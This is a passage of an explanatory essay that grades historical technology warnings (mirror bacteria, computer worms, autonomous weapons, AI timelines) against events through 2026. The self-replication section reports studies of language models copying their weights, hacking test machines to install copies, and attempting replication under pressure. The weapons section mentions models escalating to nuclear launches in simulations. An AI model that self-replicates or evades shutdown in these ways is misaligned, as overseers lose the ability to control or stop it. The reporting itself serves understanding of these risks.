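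AI may make the necessary knowledge easier to get. In a 2024 experiment by the research organization RAND, teams that planned a biological attack with the help of a language model did no better than teams that had only the internet. Models have since improved greatly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical laboratory questions in their own specialties. Answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work, and how much such answers would help a beginner is unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

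The closest modern counterpart to grey goo is a mirror bacterium. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants, like the "tough omnivorous 'bacteria'" in Drexler's book. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells. Their proposal is close to Joy's relinquishment, but it is much easier to accept because it covers only one narrow kind of research, with few commercial uses so far.

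In 2002, the cosmologist Martin Rees predicted that by the end of 2020, bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event. Steven Pinker bet against it in 2017, with $400 at stake. Covid-19 then killed millions of people, and Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory. In June 2025, a World Health Organization expert group said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not provided. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin. The bet is still undecided because Rees and Pinker agreed on a date and a number of casualties, but had no way to settle it if the cause could not be established.

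### Worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. Worms existed well before Joy's essay. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released one that disrupted thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time.

The Slammer worm came close to demonstrating Drexler's arithmetic in practice. It appeared on January 25, 2003, and exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software. David Moore and colleagues estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, more than a hundred times as fast as Drexler's assemblers. Within ten minutes the worm had reached over 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Its growth then slowed because its copies clogged the network connections they needed to spread and ran out of new computers to infect.

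Slammer's traffic knocked out cash machines, delayed flights and forced emergency dispatchers near Seattle to work on paper, even though the worm carried no instructions to destroy anything. One security firm estimated the cost at about $1 billion, though such figures are little better than guesses. Microsoft had published a fix six months before the outbreak.

This fits Joy's description of a nuisance, but later worms did more harm. Around 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In 2017 WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. NotPetya, which the Russian military released the same year, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. Joy was right about most worms,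 but wrong that the worst they could do was disable a machine or a network. By then, hospitals, ports and factories depended on networks, so network failures also disrupted their physical operations.

### Why copying reached networks first

In the passage about the bottle, Drexler wrote that an assembler would need materials, energy, instructions and machinery to carry them out. Someone has to invent almost all of that for a nanomachine, but a worm needed only the instructions, because businesses and households had already bought computers, plugged them in and connected them to each other. Millions of them ran the same software with the same flaws. Slammer's code was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph.

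Programmers could also learn by trial and error, since a failed worm took its author only an evening. A laboratory might lose years on a failed assembler design. Joy treated networks as the mild case because he thought more about what a copy could do once it existed than about how hard each kind was to make. That difficulty mattered more for predicting which kind would come first.

### AI models

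The same reasoning helps explain what AI models can and can't do. A language model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights, which is easy to copy. But the copy will only run on a powerful computer with the right software, and somebody has to set it up.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could set up a copy of itself. They let two freely available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, run commands on a computer that held the model's own files. They told each model to "replicate yourself" and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program that ran its own model.

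The paper's title overstates this result. The models were told to copy themselves, had access to their own files and did not have to find a computer. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), made the test harder by requiring the copy to run on a separate device, but still gave the system access to that device.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the missing steps separately, including obtaining money, computing power and the model's weights, and keeping a copy running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The institute concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, partly because they struggled with obstacles such as identity checks.

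Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several of the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable test computer and install a working copy of a model there. Excluding trials in which the model refused, the success rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Both installed another developer's model because they had no access to their own weights. Smaller, freely available models did copy themselves, and the best of them succeeded in a third of trials. In one demonstration, a single instruction started a chain of copies that crossed four computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

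The test computers each had one easy flaw and no defenses. Security experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that real networks would be harder, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network attracts attention. That much data is several hundred million times the size of Slammer. Suitable computers are also expensive and fairly scarce, so a large model would run out of computers to copy itself to much sooner than a worm would.

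A model that can copy itself may never try to, but Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested attempted it under operational pressure. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their rules. Anthropic no longer lists autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that in simplified tests, with some security steps removed, a Chinese model called GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole self-replication process. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, struggled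 to finish it, and household devices can generally run only small models. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down".

*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems". In 2016 the Mirai worm took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers without any AI, mostly by trying factory passwords, and its operators used them to knock major websites offline. Mirai could only use the methods programmed into it. A self-replicating program that contained a capable AI model could look for new ones, so fixing a single flaw might not stop it.

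An agent may not need to copy a model to replicate itself. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* points out that a few text files define agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that uses a model hosted elsewhere. Copying those files is enough to copy the agent, which makes it nearly as portable as a computer worm. But the agent then depends on the company that runs the model, which can cut off its access.

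## Autonomous weapons

A weapon doesn't have to copy itself to be dangerous, and most writers who feared military robots said little about replication. They worried about who, or what, would decide to kill. Their warnings often ran together three kinds of decision:

- **Steering.** A person chooses the target, and the weapon finds its way there.
- **Targeting.** A person sends the weapon to an area, and it chooses what or whom to attack.
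- **Going to war.** A machine starts a war or widens one.

Armies have used weapons that steer themselves for decades, but that tells us little about whether anyone will let a machine start a war.

### Predatory machines

Manuel De Landa, a computer programmer and film critic, published *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1991. According to a 1992 *Voice Literary Supplement* piece of the same title, he imagined a robot historian who traced its own ancestry and saw humans as merely insects that had pollinated the machines. De Landa argued that armies had always used discipline to try to remove soldiers' judgment, and that computers might now let them do without soldiers. A 1993 *Wired* review, preserved by Elon University, describes the American military as already handing "advisory and even executive-level decisions to machines".

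Warner (1993), reviewing De Landa's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, explains the book's distinction between smart and intelligent weapons. A smart bomb follows a laser beam to a target that somebody chose. An intelligent weapon would look for targets itself, and De Landa called such machines "predatory". One of his two examples was BRAVE 3000, a prototype drone that provoked enemy radars into switching on and then flew into them. The other was PROWLER, a prototype unmanned tank that could treat people as prey. De Landa admitted that perfecting such weapons would take "radical new breakthroughs" and might be far off. He was also alarmed by the Strategic Computing plan, which Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had opposed.

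Warner thought the main obstacle was perception, since a radar signal is much easier to recognize than a person on video. He expected engineers to succeed by giving machines easier tasks. PROWLER, for example, could patrol a fence even if it never learned to cope with a battlefield. This was a good forecast. By the 1990s Israel was selling a drone that hunted radars, and by 2007 South Korea and Israel were deploying armed robots to guard borders.

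### Who is to blame?

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, asked whom to put on trial if an intelligent weapon committed a war crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned, and it has its reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. The argument then goes like this:

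1. Fighting a just war requires that it be possible to hold somebody responsible for each death. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin.
2. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, or if it learned to act in ways they could not predict. Parents are not responsible for what their grown children do.
3. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, punishing the officer means punishing someone for a decision they did not control.
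4. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, in a way that might satisfy a victim's grieving relatives.
5. That leaves nobody to hold responsible, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who can decide whom to shoot but cannot fully understand what they are doing.

The third step is the weakest. Courts often hold people responsible for harm they did not control but knowingly risked, such as the owner of a dangerous dog that bites a child. An officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack seems blameworthy for the same reason. Sparrow's argument works better for a machine with beliefs and values of its own, and he accepted that simpler weapons raised no new problem. *Killer Robots* drew many replies, including *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. In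 *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow granted that the case for them was stronger than critics had admitted, at least in some restricted settings, but he still opposed them.

The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a project to build what the press called a robot army, had assured Sparrow that a human would approve every decision to fire. Sparrow doubted that this would last, because combat was becoming too fast for human reactions, enemies would attack the radio links between robots and their operators, and a country that kept humans in control would be at a disadvantage against one that did not. He added that a human's approval means less if the human depends on a computer to identify the target.

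### Soldiers and schoolchildren

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, objected that the machines were not good enough. In a 2007 *Guardian* article, reprinted by Almendron as *robot wars are a reality*, he wrote that robots could not reliably tell a bus full of soldiers from one full of schoolchildren. He imagined one shooting a little girl who pointed her ice cream at it. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) added that robots could not judge whether the military value of an attack outweighed the harm to civilians, a judgment the laws of war require. He told a London meeting that year that a robot able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away, according to TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*.

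Sharkey also predicted in 2007 that an arms race "may soon" begin, because robots were becoming cheaper and easier to build. By 2008 he saw it beginning, and expected autonomous weapons to arrive piecemeal and with little warning. He wanted international laws on where and when armies could use them.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gave six reasons why robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot needn't shoot first to protect itself. It could have better sensors than a person, would feel no fear or anger, and would not ignore evidence that contradicted its expectations. It could combine information from more sources before firing, and it could report war crimes by the soldiers around it.

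Arkin's evidence was mostly about human failings. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and 17% thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade's unethical behavior. Arkin also cited the *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members, who were expecting an attack, reported that it was descending toward them.

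Arkin's team designed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. It resembles the check Weld and Etzioni wanted before an agent deleted a file and has the same weakness. If the robot mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the governor will permit the attack. Arkin listed telling civilians from fighters among the "daunting problems" he had not solved. Sharkey, in *Robot warriors*, replied that the army-funded project had ended in 2009 with no further results. Arkin's first reason also doesn't require autonomy, since the pilot of a remote-controlled drone is in no danger.

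### Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described what may have been the first attack on people by weapons that chose their own targets. Forces allied with the Libyan government had used drones to hunt down retreating fighters a year earlier. The panel wrote that one of the weapons, the Turkish-made Kargu-2, could attack without a data link to its operator, a capability the panel described as "fire, forget and find".

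The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or establish that its users had switched on the autonomous mode, though many news outlets took its report to describe the first killing by an autonomous robot. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack. Only the drone's records or testimony from someone who operated it could settle whether it killed anyone autonomously.

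### Ukraine

The evidence of AI guidance in Ukraine is much better, but most of it concerns steering. Pilots fly small attack drones by watching video from an onboard camera. The signal often fails in the last few hundred meters because of jamming or because the drone drops behind trees and buildings. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone follows the target's image from frame to frame even after losing the signal.

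Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, destroying a target takes an average of one or two drones instead of five to ten. These are the best published figures, but they came largely from people involved in the Ukrainian war effort rather than from controlled tests. Such drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI and produced nearly two million drones of all kinds.

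Reports of drones choosing targets are less certain. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognize 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked on a small scale without human control. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could find and select targets by itself. Neither source was neutral, since the company had a product to sell and the agency was describing an enemy's weapon. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports campaigners' claims that armies have tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza.

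Sparrow was therefore right that jamming would push armies toward autonomy. But both sides also found another solution to jamming, a drone that unrolls a long fiber-optic cable behind it. Nobody can jam the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact.

### Programs that propose targets

The reliance on a computer's judgment that Sparrow described may matter more at present than weapons that fire by themselves. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew about one name in ten was wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system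 as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

An official at US Central Command said in 2024 that image recognition software had also helped American forces find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked every suggestion. How well these checks protect civilians depends on whether the person checking has the time and information to disagree. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, a human approved every strike but often did little more than pass on the program's answer. Still, commanders decided how much checking to require, so it isn't hard to say who was responsible.

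### The ban on blinding lasers

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others warned that armies would soon use lasers to blind enemy soldiers permanently. Countries banned such weapons in October 1995, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, before any army had used them widely.

This warning may well have prevented the harm it predicted. The technology existed, and a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could injure soldiers' eyes. The US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser, which it said was meant for disabling enemy sights, but the Pentagon canceled it that October. The intervention came while interest in the weapons was still growing. But armies could easily give them up because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and had other ways of putting soldiers out of action.

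Autonomy is much harder to ban. It helps armies counter jamming, and an inspector can't tell from the outside whether a drone chooses its own targets. The same camera and computer can be used for steering or targeting, so a software update may be enough to let a drone that only steers itself choose targets too.

### The talks in Geneva

The same convention has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the rules would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

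The decision came at a conference in November 2026. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a *Guardian* report, names seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, that led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of binding rules and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted to ban weapons that target people and any whose effects humans can't adequately predict or control.

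But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. Stanciuc reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In the early hours of November 21, the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and have experts report back in 2028. They didn't commit to making the instrument binding.

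At the end of 2026, there is no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. The ordinary laws of war still apply, and they forbid deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. Countries that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic, whose Claude models the American military used, sought assurances that nobody would use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove critical for national defense. His objection was closer to Sharkey's than to Sparrow's, because better technology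 could remove it.

The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work. The courts disagreed about it, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

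Neither ruling decided whether machines should choose whom to kill. The dispute shows that a company's conditions can achieve little by themselves, since a government that dislikes them can look for another supplier.

### Grading the warnings

| Warning | Mechanism | Actor | Harm | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines hunt people (De Landa) | Materialized in part | Materialized | Materialized in part | None given |
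| Nobody is fairly to blame for a machine's killings (Sparrow) | Materialized in part | Materialized | Pending | None given |
| Machines mistake civilians for fighters (Sharkey) | Materialized in part | Materialized | Pending | Pending until about 2059 |
| An arms race that is hard to stop (Sharkey) | Materialized | Materialized | Materialized | "Soon", too vague to grade |

It was easy to predict that armies would pursue autonomous weapons, because they were already funding the research. But they judged their own progress poorly. Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and that did not happen. The Pentagon canceled Future Combat Systems in 2009.

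Sharkey's prediction of an arms race has held up best. Russia and Ukraine are racing to improve their drones, and Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Sharkey's 50-year estimate looks less likely to hold, since software now recognizes vehicles well. Recognizing a civilian is harder, because it can depend on what someone is doing as well as how they look. *Skynet Is Getting Closer Everyday* (2009) also records Sharkey's belief that robots would make war more common, but there is no good way to separate the effect of robots from the other causes of war.

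No government is known to have let a machine decide to go to war. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

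## Superhuman machines: the date and the route

No weapon now in use needs to be more intelligent than the people who launch it, but Vinge, Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines that would outdo people at every kind of thinking. Unlike most writers on killer robots, they gave dates, some of which are only a few years away.

### The dates

Forecasts of this kind already had a bad record by the 1990s. I. J. Good had thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The writer Charles Platt pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore named calendar years, such as 2030, because the deadline in "within thirty years" moves each time someone repeats the forecast.

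In 2001, Yudkowsky forecast that his own small team would build an AI that passed the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 (quoted in Garfinkel 2022, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*).

In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet requires each of three judges to interview the machine for two hours. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but they had only five minutes.

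| Claim | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Did not materialize |
| Yudkowsky: his team's AI passes the human level | 2020 | Did not materialize |
| Moravec: cheap computers match the brain's raw power | 2020s | Materialized, on his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Pending |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | Pending |
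| Joy: an intelligent robot becomes possible | 2030 | Pending |
| Moravec: robots as smart as people | 2040 | Pending |

Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. He estimated the brain's computing power at 100 trillion instructions per second, and in 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $2,000 that does roughly that many arithmetic operations per second. An operation isn't quite the same as an instruction, but his estimate was too rough for the difference to matter.

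Vinge's claim will be harder to judge, even in 2030. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind like ours running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind would not reach human insights even if it ran fast enough to experience a thousand years of life. Today's AI fits neither description. It is much faster than people and beats nearly all of them at some very difficult work, yet it fails at things a competent office worker can do.

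### What AI can do now

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI announced 377 results on October 6, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One was a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that is more than 160 years old. The same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely any efficient program can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems.

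Within weeks, on November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and that two organizations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day. The proof came without a paper explaining it. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

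METR measures progress on more ordinary work, mostly software, by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). If the faster pace held, the horizon would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

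The 27-hour figure is rough because, in METR's January 2026 set of tasks, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more. The rest relied on estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the date of any milestone by only about four months.

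A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is large, and Naam finds it is growing, though it counts against the extrapolations more than against METR's measurements.

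METR also found that models were weak at work no program can grade. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern fits how companies train models. A program can check a proof or run code thousands of times an hour and reward whatever works, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good.

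Progress on physical work lags too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Joy's and Moravec's predictions were about robots, so they are further from coming true than Kurzweil's, which requires only that a machine converse.

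### The route

The writers of the period mostly expected one of three routes:

- **Copying the brain.** Kurzweil thought that detailed brain scans would reveal how to write the software. Hanson thought someone might copy a brain into a computer without understanding it.
- **Writing the program.** Yudkowsky expected a few programmers with deep insights to design a reasoning system that could rewrite its own code.
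- **Merging with machines.** Vinge thought that people closely linked to computers would probably become superhuman before any computer did on its own.

Brain copying has progressed, but slowly. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and even a complete diagram isn't a working copy.

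The successful route was to train networks on human writing. In outline, it works like this:

1. Developers start with a network whose parameters, or weights, are random.
2. They give it a passage of text and have it estimate the probability of each possible next word.
3. An algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly so that the word that really came next would have been more likely.
4. After trillions of words, the network has picked up grammar, facts and many habits of reasoning, because all of these help it predict.
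5. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then on problems with checkable solutions, where they reward the attempts that succeed.

Machines became capable largely by reading what people had written, and nobody had to understand the brain or work out the rules of thought. Kurzweil came close to this in 1999, when he predicted that by 2029 computers would have read everything people had written. But he listed the reading as an achievement of intelligent machines rather than the source of their abilities.

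Moravec was wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. In *Robot*, he expected them to retrace evolution, with robots about as clever as a lizard in 2010, a mouse in 2020, a monkey in 2030 and a person in 2040, and with abstract reasoning coming last. Programs now prove famous theorems, while robots do housework poorly. In 1988 he had observed that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to make them see and move, which predicted the order better than his timetable did.

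It is less clear whether training on human writing limits what the machines can discover. The October proof relied partly on methods that human number theorists had recently developed, and a mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new construction.

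### "Just tweaking some parameters"

One half of the excuse Vinge imagined for his startled researchers almost literally describes the third training step. This is partly luck, since he can hardly have had language models in mind. The other half, that all their previous models had been "catatonic", has been wrong so far. Each generation of models has been somewhat more capable than the last, and researchers have charted the improvement. Particular abilities have still surprised people, including the sudden strength in mathematics. But Vinge was describing the start of a runaway, which has not clearly begun, so his prediction can't be judged yet.

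Vinge was more accurate in expecting thinking machines to arrive only after computers had become much more powerful than brains. The data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024 had 100,000 chips, each capable of nearly a quadrillion simple operations a second. Their combined speed was about a million times Moravec's figure for the brain. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, but discovering one by training took much more than a brain has, as Vinge expected.

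Vinge's claim that enhancing people would be "a much easier road" than building AI has not held up. The brain has no convenient place to attach a device. Vinge thought a link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. In 2024 the first person with an implant from Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, controlled a cursor at about eight bits per second by the company's own measure, which is enough to change a paralyzed person's life but not to make anyone superhuman.

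Chess was a fairer test because it did not require surgery. Vinge proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter tournaments, and organizers did. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. For a while, such teams were stronger than either humans or computers alone. Then the programs improved until a human teammate had little or nothing to add.

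The Riemann proof could count in Vinge's favor, since a mathematician guided the search in the kind of human-computer teamwork Vinge wanted. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge moved the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But this teamwork became possible only after a very capable AI had been built, so it doesn't show that enhancing humans was easier than building AI. If mathematics develops as chess did, the partnership may not last long either.

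### Would one project leap ahead?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length on a shared blog what would happen once AI began improving itself. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" jump, which they nicknamed "FOOM". In his scenario, a small team would find some key insights and build a program that could improve its own code. Within weeks or even hours, the program would be far more intelligent than anything else on Earth. He thought the team would need perhaps ten more insights and very little hardware, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind as intelligent as a person's.

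Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow enormously faster, but with many companies and machines growing together. He argued that most technologies improve through thousands of small innovations, too many for any single project to produce, and that these spread as people buy, copy and standardize them.

The dispute matters because no one could restrain a lone project that leapt ahead, while companies that improve together can restrain each other. Neither man's main prediction can be tested until AI can do AI research without people, but both also made smaller predictions. In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn went through some 700 pages of the debate and its sequels to score these, asking for each one whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

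| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, lead to AI? | No | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or copied brains? | AI | Copied brains, by a little | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help its rivals? | Seldom | Yes | Hanson |
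| Does progress depend on enormous computing power? | No | Largely | Hanson |
| Do machines need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much less, with the right design | Yes | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson did slightly better. That seems fair, though 1a3orn gives him too much credit in the row on sharing. Readers objected that developers still can't simply combine what two separately trained language models have learned, and that companies usually train a new model from scratch. Methods and hardware do spread easily.

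Yudkowsky reads the evidence differently. He took AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, as proof that a good design can do without human knowledge. The program played better because it did not rely on the strategy people had developed over centuries. He has also argued that GPT-3, a simple network that could do many unrelated things, fits his side of the debate better than Hanson's. 1a3orn searched the text of the debate for the prediction Yudkowsky remembered making and could not find it. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level AI would be good at many things, but he had not clearly said that its design would be simple.

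Go is a poor model for the rest of the world, because its rules are fixed and a program can easily play millions of games. Today's most general systems started from a large share of everything people have written. Hanson was right that this knowledge mattered but wrong about how machines would get it. He admired Cyc, whose staff typed in facts one at a time. Yudkowsky saw that entering facts by hand would never work, but he didn't foresee that a neural network could learn the same knowledge from text.

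The row on computing power matters most for the main dispute. A breakthrough that runs on a desktop computer could happen in anybody's basement, but rivals and governments have some chance of noticing one that needs a data center, because it also requires investors, electricity and scarce chips.

### Garfinkel's critique

Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that people gave Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk too much weight, given how earlier ones had turned out. Besides the 2001 forecast, Garfinkel cited Yudkowsky's belief in 1999, at about age twenty, that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and lead to human extinction by default. Garfinkel also cited Yudkowsky's suggestion in the 2008 debate that a self-improving AI with nanotechnology might multiply the world's economic output by 100 billion billion (twenty orders of magnitude) in little more than a week. Garfinkel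 thought that such an extreme prediction needed very strong arguments, and that Yudkowsky had offered weak ones, such as the small size of the human genome.

Garfinkel described the examples as "cherry-picked", so they don't show how often Yudkowsky was right. Garfinkel later conceded that the post hadn't done enough to support its conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. Other readers objected that someone who never makes bold claims won't have embarrassing ones on record, and that Yudkowsky had seen the importance of AI risk long before most researchers.

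Both sides have a point. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to distrust his dates and his most confident probabilities, but it doesn't refute his arguments, which anyone can examine without trusting him.

### What 2026 changes

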